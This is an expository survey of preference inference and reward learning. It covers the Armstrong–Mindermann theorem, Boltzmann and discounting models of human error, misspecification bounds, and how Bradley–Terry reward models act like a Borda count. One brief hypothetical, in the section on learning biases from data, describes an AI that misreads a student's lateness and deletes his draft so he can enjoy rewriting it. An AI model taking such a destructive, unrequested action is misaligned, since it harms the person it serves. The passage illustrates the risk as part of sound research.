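1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it with one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where a is the length of that instruction.
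2. A program for the behaviour needs only a few more lines to become a degenerate pair. For the goalless reading, these lines set every score to 0 and present the behaviour as a planner that ignores the scores. So K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b.
3. Together, these give K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b for every pair that fits, including the simplest.

The second part follows from the fact that reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs.

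The constants a and b don't grow with the complexity of the person. If it takes billions of bits to describe someone's behaviour, a few extra lines of code make almost no difference. The goalless dieter's fixed rules aren't clumsy by this measure either, because the program can generate them in whatever way is shortest, even by simulating a weak-willed dieter.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and mistakes, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a learner that favours simplicity would reject it. They point out that a reasonable pair has to include how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. For example, in one study the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate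 than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgments.

These arguments are weaker than the theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe them as mostly qualitative. If people really do pursue goals through a faulty process, the shortest program for their behaviour may simulate that process. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, even if a full account of the person's biases is long. But the learner would still have to choose among the reasonable pair, the degenerate pairs, and a reversed version of the reasonable pair that has every goal backwards.

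There is little reason to expect the reversed twin to be the longer one. An instruction to pick the lowest score is as short as one to pick the highest, and a list of things to avoid is as short as a list of things to seek. If the twin were longer, even a small difference could break the tie. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves the probability, so ten extra bits mean odds of about 1,000 to 1.

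### Does the result depend on how simplicity is measured?

The theorem depends to some extent on the choice of programming language, because Kolmogorov complexity does. One could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes pages to describe. The theorem is false in that language, but its inventor would already have to know which pair is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs.

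Another option is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The perfectly rational reading looks slow, because its planner has to rerun the program for the person's behaviour to score each available action. The goalless reading avoids this penalty because it runs that program only once. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other two degenerate readings also avoid it if the planner can inspect the reward's code and take a shortcut. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because the perfectly rational reading has a trivial planner and the goalless reading has a trivial reward. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate readings, but not a mixture that treats the dieter as goalless in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the other half.

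The proof doesn't cover every possible measure of simplicity, however. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an informal version of the argument. In a note introducing that version, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says the argument doesn't clearly extend to all the methods that machine learning uses to favour simple models, but he still finds it suggestive.

A commenter on that post objected that common sense quickly rules out the absurd readings. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to reject the anti-rational and goalless readings. But the sandwich counts as evidence only if we already assume that he would rather not be stabbed. Armstrong replied that many other wrong readings would remain, and that excluding them all would amount to writing the right answer by hand. The commenter expected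 a few checks to make the dangerous readings rare and Armstrong did not, but neither had worked out a list of checks to test.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a similar doubt about the theorem's practical importance. Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and nobody thinks he was trying to lose and won by mistake. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong agrees that this reading would be ridiculous. It is ridiculous because we know that grandmasters are good at chess and that players in important matches want to win. The theorem allows an AI to conclude that Kasparov was trying to win if someone gives it assumptions like these.

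### Why better prediction doesn't solve the problem

All the readings of the dieter make the same predictions, so their accuracy can't show which reading is right. An AI that only had to predict her behaviour could use any of them, but an AI that had to satisfy her preferences would need the right one. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws this contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute beliefs and desires to something in order to predict it.

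Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well, but a perfect model of a person only allows an AI to imitate her. An assistant that imitated the dieter would eat the cake. To do better than her, it has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of her errors "the main affair". He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Training one is also difficult, because models are usually tested on how well they predict, and a model can predict well without correctly separating errors from preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example in AI agents. Modelling both their preferences and their decision-making errors improved predictions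 of how they played games, but did not establish a unique way to separate the two.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is about right. Inferring a driver's destination is manageable, but inferring what someone wants from the design of a city probably isn't. He also suspects that cognitive science may never find the missing answer and may instead show that the question was not well defined.

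Looking inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a hand that only one unlikely combination of cards could beat. Her opponent Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if we know which part of the program is the estimate, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

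Even if we understand completely how an agent works, we may not be able to tell what it wants. Armstrong imagines a machine that presses one button until an outside observer flips a switch, and then presses another. Someone who has read the machine's entire program could still conclude that the observer overrode its preferences, freed it to act on preferences it already had, or changed its preferences.

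### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. The AI can't derive these from observation alone, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones would be enough for it to infer the rest from data.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) calculate how much an AI can learn about a person's preferences under the mild assumption that she learns from experience. They first assume only that her choices improve over time, so that on average she ends up doing about as well as if she had always taken the best action. An AI can then learn her best action by treating her latest choice as the best one, but no method is guaranteed to learn how she values the alternatives. If a film viewer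 settles on thrillers, the AI learns that she likes thrillers best, but not whether she finds comedies almost as good or can't stand them. The AI can recover her full reward, apart from a constant, under the stronger assumption that she chooses with a known degree of randomness and that her own estimates of what she likes become accurate. But even under the mild assumption, the AI would take any mistake that lasts long enough for a preference. It would conclude that eating cake at parties is best for the dieter, since she never stops doing it.

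The dieter's expressed regret is evidence about her goals only if the AI assumes that people are usually sincere and know something about their own mistakes. Without that assumption, her words are just more behaviour, and the AI can still read her as perfectly rational. On that reading, she eats the cake because she wants to and expresses regret because she wants to do that too. The assumption is reasonable but has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions.

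*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers how far a few such assumptions could go. In its optimistic scenario, people label some examples for the AI, such as cases of bias or genuine preference. The labels give the AI a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then learn much more from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. Without them, it could treat this writing as more behaviour to predict, much as we discount the literal content of a dishonest politician's speech. In the pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise because preferences and biases are too closely entangled. The moral preference for purity, for example, reuses part of the emotion of disgust. The AI would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes elsewhere, and greater intelligence would not correct those mistakes.

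In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the dieter eats cake but would approve of an assistant that hid it, bias may explain the difference. The AI would still need some labels to decide whether to trust the behaviour or the approval. People's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be less tempted by cake, could help it decide.

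The necessary assumptions might also come from shared human psychology. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people routinely infer what others are trying to do, even when the attempt fails. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. An AI could try to copy these assumptions, but people make such judgments easily without being able to explain how, and extracting the assumptions from a brain would raise the same problem of interpretation as extracting the preferences.

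Language models may already have absorbed many of these assumptions from human writing, as Armstrong argues in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*. Given a written description of the dieter, a current chatbot would presumably choose the weak-willed reading. Tests of how well language models infer goals give mixed results. In simulations reported in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot did not know in advance which goals a person might have. A method that used only the person's actions guessed the right goal about 50% of the time. A system that also used a language model was right 57.5% of the time without asking questions and 75% to 79% of the time when it asked them, so most of the improvement came from asking. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) had language models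 identify people's hidden goals from their plans in 100 planning problems, with varied success.

These tests have right answers because the researchers set the goals. A language model's own choices are a poor substitute for a person's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) found that five models from 2025 chose goals very differently from people. Most either stuck to the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly.

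Developers could also train an AI on examples in which they know both the behaviour and the reward behind it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated robot arms. In one test, the demonstrations showed an arm reaching towards a goal but never picking anything up. The system inferred rewards from these gestures, and a robot trained on those rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. The method doesn't need a model of the demonstrator's mistakes, but new demonstrators must make the same kinds of mistakes as those in the training examples. It also needs the true rewards for those examples, which in this study came from the simulator. The paper leaves open how to apply the method when those rewards have to be estimated, as they would for the dieter.

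## Does modelling human error recover the values behind it?

Behaviour alone can't show which of a person's actions are mistakes, so an AI needs some assumption about how people make mistakes. One approach is to model the person as a planner with specific errors, then search for the reward that would lead that planner to do what the person did. If the errors are the right ones, that reward should reflect what the person wants.

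### The noisily rational person

The simplest planner of this kind is perfect rationality plus noise, known as the *Boltzmann model*. The probability that a person takes action a in situation s is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The number β is the *rationality constant*. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores multiplied by β, so standard RLHF assumes that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational.

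Inferring values with the Boltzmann model works well if people really behave as the model assumes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that the learner then infers a reward that ranks every possible way of behaving exactly as the true one does. But the model assumes that the worse a mistake is, the less often a person makes it, so a serious mistake that someone makes every day looks like a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A Boltzmann learner would correctly predict that he will smoke tomorrow, but wrongly conclude that he would rather smoke than quit.

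### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built a model of a planner who can make two systematic errors. She can have false beliefs, and she can abandon her own plans because of *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures her impatience. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to her now, so she prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so from a month away she prefers to wait for the $110, then switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

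The simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A simple preference for the café doesn't explain this, and neither does one for doughnuts, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started.

Discounting does explain it. Suppose k is 1 and a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice when she eats it and −6 one step later, while the café is worth 2 and then 6. The café is worth more in total, 8 compared with 4. The doughnut shop is five steps away and the café seven, so at the start the discounted values are 0.92 for the café and 0.81 for the doughnut, and she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 7 to her and the café 2.2, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call Alice *Naive* because she expects her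 future self to weigh things as she does now. Beth has similar tastes but is *Sophisticated*. She foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The learner sees only the route. It considers every combination of how much the person values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, whether she is Naive, Sophisticated or doesn't discount at all, how impatient she is and how noisy her choices are. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination:

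P(combination | route) ∝ P(route | combination) × P(combination).

If Alice knows what is open, two kinds of explanation for her route remain likely. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is Naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. If a noodle shop along Beth's route is closed, she may also have made her detour because she was heading there and didn't know it was closed.

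In one example, someone ends up at a doughnut chain on two walks and at a café on one. A learner that ignores discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts. A model that accounts for discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because her detour on the third walk makes sense as a way to avoid temptation.

Evans and colleagues checked whether these inferences are reasonable by asking people to interpret the same walks. One group of 120 people knew that the walker's beliefs were accurate and had seen her choose the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best one for Beth's. Another 71 people didn't have this information and wrote their own explanations. The model's three most likely explanations for each route were also the three most common in their answers, although false beliefs and ordinary preferences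 ranked above temptation. In the example with three walks, 27 of 50 people (54%) thought the walker preferred the café. This doesn't show a clear majority view, but it suggests that many people don't simply count visits.

These experiments test whether the model interprets behaviour as people do. They can't show that either interpretation is right, because the walkers are fictional and have no true preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for later work.

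### Learning the errors from data

A researcher who specifies a model of human error by hand may choose the wrong errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late because he underestimated the work. An AI that attributed his behaviour to hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that he enjoys writing late into the night, and delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

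One approach trains a neural network to imitate a person's planner (the process that turns her values into actions), whatever errors it makes. This approach assumes that she plans in the same way across similar tasks. That doesn't rule out an anti-rational planner, which would choose the actions she values least, so a second assumption is needed. In one version, the AI knows her true reward for some of the tasks and learns her planner from those. In the other, it assumes that she is close to rational, so the network first learns to imitate a perfectly rational agent, and training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

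They tested both versions on 12 simulated people moving around grids with 14 squares to a side, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Each result is the reward that an ideal agent would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the most it could earn:

| Simulated person | Network assuming perfect rationality | Network assuming Boltzmann rationality | Network that learned the errors from known rewards | Exact calculation assuming rationality |
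| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 87% | 74% | 87% | 98% |
| Naive discounter | 86% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
| Rational with noise | 9% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Naive discounter with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Learning the errors worked better on average than either fixed assumption. The version without known rewards also did well, at about 86%, but only because the network was first trained to imitate a rational agent. When Shah and colleagues skipped that stage, the result fell to 3%.

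The last column shows the loss from using a network, which only approximates planning. For a rational person, the network did 11 percentage points worse than an exact calculation. The exact calculation even beat the learned planner for a Naive discounter without noise, although it wrongly assumed that she was rational. This is probably because an agent only has to find the best square to do well in these grids, and most of these people eventually reached it. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning people's errors was smaller than the loss from approximate planning, at least with the networks of 2019. The later robot-arm experiments by Schwarzer and colleagues inferred the reward without modelling the planner.

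### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that someone whose errors are known can reveal more about what she wants than a rational person can. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or irrational in other ways, and calculated how much an ideal learner could infer from each one's behaviour. Using real people would have been circular, because finding out their true rewards would have required assumptions about their errors.

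In one simulation, a driver must merge into a lane between two other cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way no matter how much she cares about speed. One who plans only three steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed, but otherwise goes off the road to overtake the car in front. There are four possible reward functions, so identifying the right one takes two bits of information. The short-sighted driver's behaviour provides about one bit, and the far-sighted driver's provides almost none.

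Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person who slightly prefers tea to coffee always picks tea, and so does one who can't stand coffee. If both are Boltzmann-rational, the first will pick coffee far more often, and how often each person picks it shows how strong their preference is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases rational choices reveal nothing about the reward while Boltzmann-rational choices identify it completely. In randomly generated problems, every irrationality they tried except loss aversion was more informative than rationality at some level of severity, though many levels made inference worse.

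A learner makes these gains only if it has the right model. When the simulated people had a systematic error and the learner assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise, it could do worse than if it had kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. In many cases, though, the learner did much better than this if it was given the type of error but not its severity. It also did better if its model included short-sightedness but used the wrong formula for it.

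### How wrong can the model be?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slightly wrong model of human error can lead to inferred values that are either slightly wrong or completely wrong. This matters because nobody expects a perfect model of human error.

Their pessimistic theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any model of the person, any set of observations and any margin of error, however small, there is a person who fits the model within that margin and whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. Suppose an AI sees someone set a thermostat to exactly 23.417 degrees and infers that she likes a warm room. The way she makes choices could be almost identical to what the AI assumed, except that when she wants a cold room, she chooses settings extremely close to 23.417 slightly more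 often than the AI's model predicts. The range of these settings is so narrow that the difference barely changes her overall behaviour, but it makes this particular observation much more likely to mean that she wants the room cold.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the observed data. Their optimistic theorem excludes it with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as the reward changes in one direction, it can't become more likely again as the reward changes further in that direction. Under this condition,

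expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model,

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. If researchers halve the error in the model, they halve the worst error they can expect in the reward. For short-sightedness and for false beliefs about what actions do, they also showed that the error in the model is at most proportional to the size of the bias. The condition seems natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

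Hong and colleagues then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect piloting inferred the wrong landing spot, and its estimates improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic. This is encouraging, but the learner only had to infer a single number, the position of the pad, which the researchers already knew. They built the model of the players by imitating their recorded play. That is possible when everyone's goal is known, but it doesn't show how to separate goals from errors when the goal is unknown.

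Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead asked which errors in a model are harmless. They count an inferred reward as correct if it ranks all *policies* (complete rules for what to do in every situation) in the same order as the true reward. An error is then harmless only if the person's real behaviour is what the model would predict for some reward with that same ranking. For example, a wrong value of β is harmless. Someone with twice the assumed β behaves exactly like someone with the assumed β whose rewards are all twice as large, and doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking. Ignoring the dieter's weakness for cake is not harmless, because the Boltzmann model would predict her behaviour at parties for someone who likes cake, and that reward ranks policies differently from a wish to lose weight.

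Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper replaces this yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards, which is zero when two rewards rank all policies alike. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the squared distance between the rewards' parameters. If every reward becomes 1,000 times larger, that distance is very large but no decision changes. A tiny reward for eating cake and a tiny penalty for it are very close by the same measure, but they lead to opposite actions.

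The two groups' results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues describe what happens on average when their condition holds, while Skalse and Abate describe what a learner can guarantee. But nobody can check that condition for a real person without already knowing a lot about her planner. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when the condition fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it. Simulations by Chan and colleagues also suggest that the danger extends beyond contrived quirks, since ordinary short-sightedness was enough to mislead a Boltzmann learner. Better models of error probably lead to better estimates of what people want, but this work offers no way to tell when a model is good enough.

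### People who are still learning

Most of this research assumes that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the AI watches her, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues drop that assumption. They consider someone who chooses with Boltzmann noise and whose own estimates of what she likes become accurate over time. Their method counts her choices and applies the Boltzmann formula in reverse. If a viewer has picked thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%, and β is 1, the genres' scores are the logarithms of those shares, shifted so that they add up to zero: 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early experiments distort the shares, but less so as she makes more choices.

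The AI's error is guaranteed to shrink towards zero if the person's error does. The bound on the AI's error is much looser when the person rarely chooses some option, because the AI then has little evidence about it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture limited thinking, since someone who fit it perfectly would have to know exactly how good each option is.

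### Choices that depend on a label

Online shops mark some products as "bestseller" or "editor's pick", and these labels change what people buy. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, model the effect by adding a bonus to a product's utility when it has a label:

utility of x = u(x) + v(x) with the label, and u(x) without it.

The bonus v(x) can differ between products but can't be negative, and the range of products stays fixed. They proved that some pair of u and v explains all of a shopper's choices, even if they change with the labelling, if and only if removing a label from a product she didn't choose never changes her choice. Someone who buys x when only y has a label, but z when nothing has one, fails this condition.

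The model can also be tested on total sales, where violations are harder to spot. Suppose 70% of shoppers buy product a when nothing has a label, 45% do when only b or only c has one, and 10% do when both have one. The model rules out these figures, even though they look like the choices of shoppers who are drawn to labels. Under the model, a shopper abandons a when both rivals have labels only if at least one of the labels would have been enough by itself. Each label alone lowers a's share by 25 points, so the two together can lower it by at most 50, and at least 20% of shoppers should still buy a.

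With a version of the model based on choice probabilities, the analyst can calculate the utilities with and without labels, but not their scale. An "editor's pick" label may tell the shopper something true about the product, in which case her choice with the label is the better-informed one. The analyst therefore can't assume that u is what she really wants and v is the error. The model separates the effect of the label from everything else, but someone still has to decide whether that effect is a mistake.

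### Separating goals from beliefs

Developers often train robots by showing an evaluator two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. Her answer depends on what she expects to happen after each clip ends. A chess player may prefer the clip in which her side captures the queen, but only because she expects the capture to lead to a win. If the AI scores a clip only by what happens in it, it may learn to value capturing queens for its own sake.

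Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add a second term for her expectations:

score of a clip = rewards during the clip + V(final situation),

where V is how much future reward she expects from that point, rightly or wrongly. The AI learns the rewards and V together from her choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose she wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She will prefer clips in which it goes left. An earlier method, which assumes that her beliefs are correct, would infer that she wants the robot on the left. With the extra term, V absorbs her false belief and the reward stays on the treasure.

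The recovered reward provably ranks complete futures as the person comparing clips does, under two assumptions. Some reward must describe her preferences over complete futures, and she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following the first to the one she imagines following the second. What she imagines can be wrong, but she must think the clip makes no difference to what happens in the very long run.

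In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, two evaluators had the same goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. The AI recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, a lot for such a small grid, to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the gap between the best and worst squares. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because V then cancels out. The method corrects for false beliefs about the future but not for temptation. If an evaluator always picks the clip with cake because she is tempted, the AI will still learn that she wants cake.

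### Response times as evidence

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they don't, so the time they take is evidence that a record of their choices leaves out. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. A running tally in the person's mind drifts towards the better option, at a speed equal to the difference in reward, while random noise pushes it back and forth. She decides when it reaches a fixed distance on either side. If a choice of B counts as +1 and a choice of A as −1, then

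r(B) − r(A) = average choice / (2 × average response time).

Decision time is most useful when the choices are nearly unanimous. In the model's units, when the reward difference is 4, people choose B in 98% of trials and take 0.12 on average to decide. When the difference is 8, they choose B in 99.97% of trials and take 0.06. Telling these two cases apart from the choices alone would take many repetitions, but the average decision time is half as long in the second.

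Sun and colleagues wanted a model that could predict a new person's choices from a few examples, without retraining. They tested it on recorded choices by 42 people between pairs of foods. After 16 examples from people unlike those in the training data, it predicted their choices with 70.5% accuracy when given their response times and 63.1% without them. In simulations, response times improved accuracy for unfamiliar people but slightly reduced it for familiar ones.

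They also claim that a model can't adapt to new people from choices alone, however much data it has, but their proof covers only a simplified single-layer network. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, how often someone picks one option over another shows how strongly she prefers it, so the limit comes from what that network can compute, not from the choices.

The formula for response times assumes that the drift-diffusion model is correct, and the guarantee relies on averaging over many people with the same reward. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably. An evaluator comparing two long chatbot answers may be slow because she is reading carefully or because her phone rang. A fast choice shows only that the preference was strong when she made it. If the dieter takes the cake without hesitation, an AI that timed her would become more confident that she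 wanted it.

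## What does a standard reward model learn from contradictory choices?

The standard way of training a chatbot fits the Bradley–Terry model to all of an evaluator's choices at once, without modeling her temptations, false beliefs or hesitation. Where her choices contradict each other, the result is a compromise. For example, the person with the three email drafts chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time.

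### Fitting the three drafts

Suppose she compares each pair 100 times. At the best-fitting scores, the number of wins the model predicts for each draft equals the number it actually had, an identity that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace back to work by Zermelo in 1929. Draft A won 70 + 40 = 110 comparisons, B won 100 and C won 90. If σ is the logistic function, the scores must therefore satisfy

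σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = 1.1,

and the matching sums for B and C are 1.0 and 0.9. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set r(B) to 0. B's sum is exactly 1, which forces r(C) = −r(A). Writing x for A's score leaves σ(x) + σ(2x) = 1.1, and x comes out at about 0.13.

The model therefore ranks the drafts A, B, C. It predicts that she will choose A over C 57% of the time, but she does so only 40% of the time. For each of the other two pairs, it predicts 53% when the true figure is 70%. The scores describe weak but consistent preferences, although her actual preferences are stronger and contradictory.

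Now suppose the developer asks about one pair ten times as often as the others. Her choice rates stay the same, but the scores don't:

| Pair asked about ten times as often | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +0.13 | 0 | −0.13 | A, B, C |
| A and C | −0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | C, B, A |
| B and C | +0.14 | +0.30 | −0.44 | B, A, C |

For the second row, the condition on A's score becomes σ(x) + 10σ(2x) = 0.7 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.7, so x is about −0.15. C comes first whenever the developer asks about A and C more than twice as often as about each of the other pairs. At exactly twice as often, each draft wins half of its comparisons and all three get the same score.

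The choice of questions can therefore put any of the three drafts first. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general result behind this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Training minimises the average gap between predicted and actual choice rates, weighting each pair by how often evaluators compared it. Given enough data, these weights don't affect the answer if the Bradley–Terry model is right, because one set of scores fits every pair perfectly, but if it is wrong, they determine which pairs the model gets wrong. A developer can influence the ranking this way without intending to. For example, they might reasonably ask more questions about close calls, and since A against C is this person's closest call, doing so would put C first.

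A standard reward model has too few scores to fit contradictory choices, so making the scores more flexible wouldn't help. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that n options have n(n−1)/2 separate choice rates, one for each pair, but the model has only n−1 free numbers to fit them. For ten answers, that is 45 rates and nine numbers. Some researchers add the missing numbers by representing cycles directly, or by splitting preferences into a consistent part and a cyclic part, as in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026).

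The next stage of training can magnify a small gap in scores, such as the 0.27 between A and C. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k × score), where k is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is smaller. If the chatbot started out writing the three drafts equally often and k is 10, it ends up writing A 75% of the time and C 5% of the time. With the scores from the second row of the table, which come from the same person's choices, it writes C 79% of the time and A 4%.

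### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of the compromise. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an evaluator's answer but never reaches the reward model, such as her identity, her mood, or the instructions she was following. The adviser's teaching timetable is hidden context if the training data records only which meeting places she picked. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks the options by *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

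In an election with m candidates, the Borda rule gives a candidate m−1 points for each voter who ranks it first, m−2 for each who ranks it second, and so on down to 0. A candidate's points from one voter are therefore the number of rivals it beats on that voter's ballot. Dividing its total by the number of voters and the number of rivals gives its average win rate, the probability that it beats a randomly chosen rival. The theorem follows from the identity about wins, because raising an option's score raises its predicted wins against every other option, so an option with a higher score must actually have won more.

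This rule can pick an option that most people would reject. Suppose an evaluator wants short answers on 60% of days and long ones on the other 40%. She compares a short answer, a long answer, and a rambling answer, which is the long one with padding. She ranks them short, long, rambling on days when she wants short answers, and long, rambling, short on the other days.

| Answer | Against short | Against long | Against rambling | Average |
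| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

She chooses the short answer over each of the others 60% of the time, but the long answer has a higher average win rate, so the reward model ranks it first. The model even predicts that she will choose long over short 58% of the time. The long answer ranks first because it beats the rambling one so often, even though the rambling one is never her first choice. If the developer had left out the rambling answer, the short one would have ranked first.

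This outcome has some merit, because the long answer is her first or second choice every day, while the short one is her last choice on 40% of days. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring options that nobody strongly objects to. Critics usually object that it also favours bland options over distinctive ones. But a developer who thinks that training recovers what the evaluator wants has adopted one of many voting rules without choosing it. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If she falsely ranked the long answer last on the days she prefers the short one, the long answer's average would fall to 40% and the short one would win.

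Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and minus 1 point to the rest, who find it annoying. On average it is worth 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. The same can happen with one person who has a mild preference on most days and a strong opposite one on a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

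They also show that the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average value if hidden context disturbs the value of every option independently and in the same way. General carelessness might meet this condition, but the dieter's weakness for cake doesn't, because it raises the value of one option in one situation.

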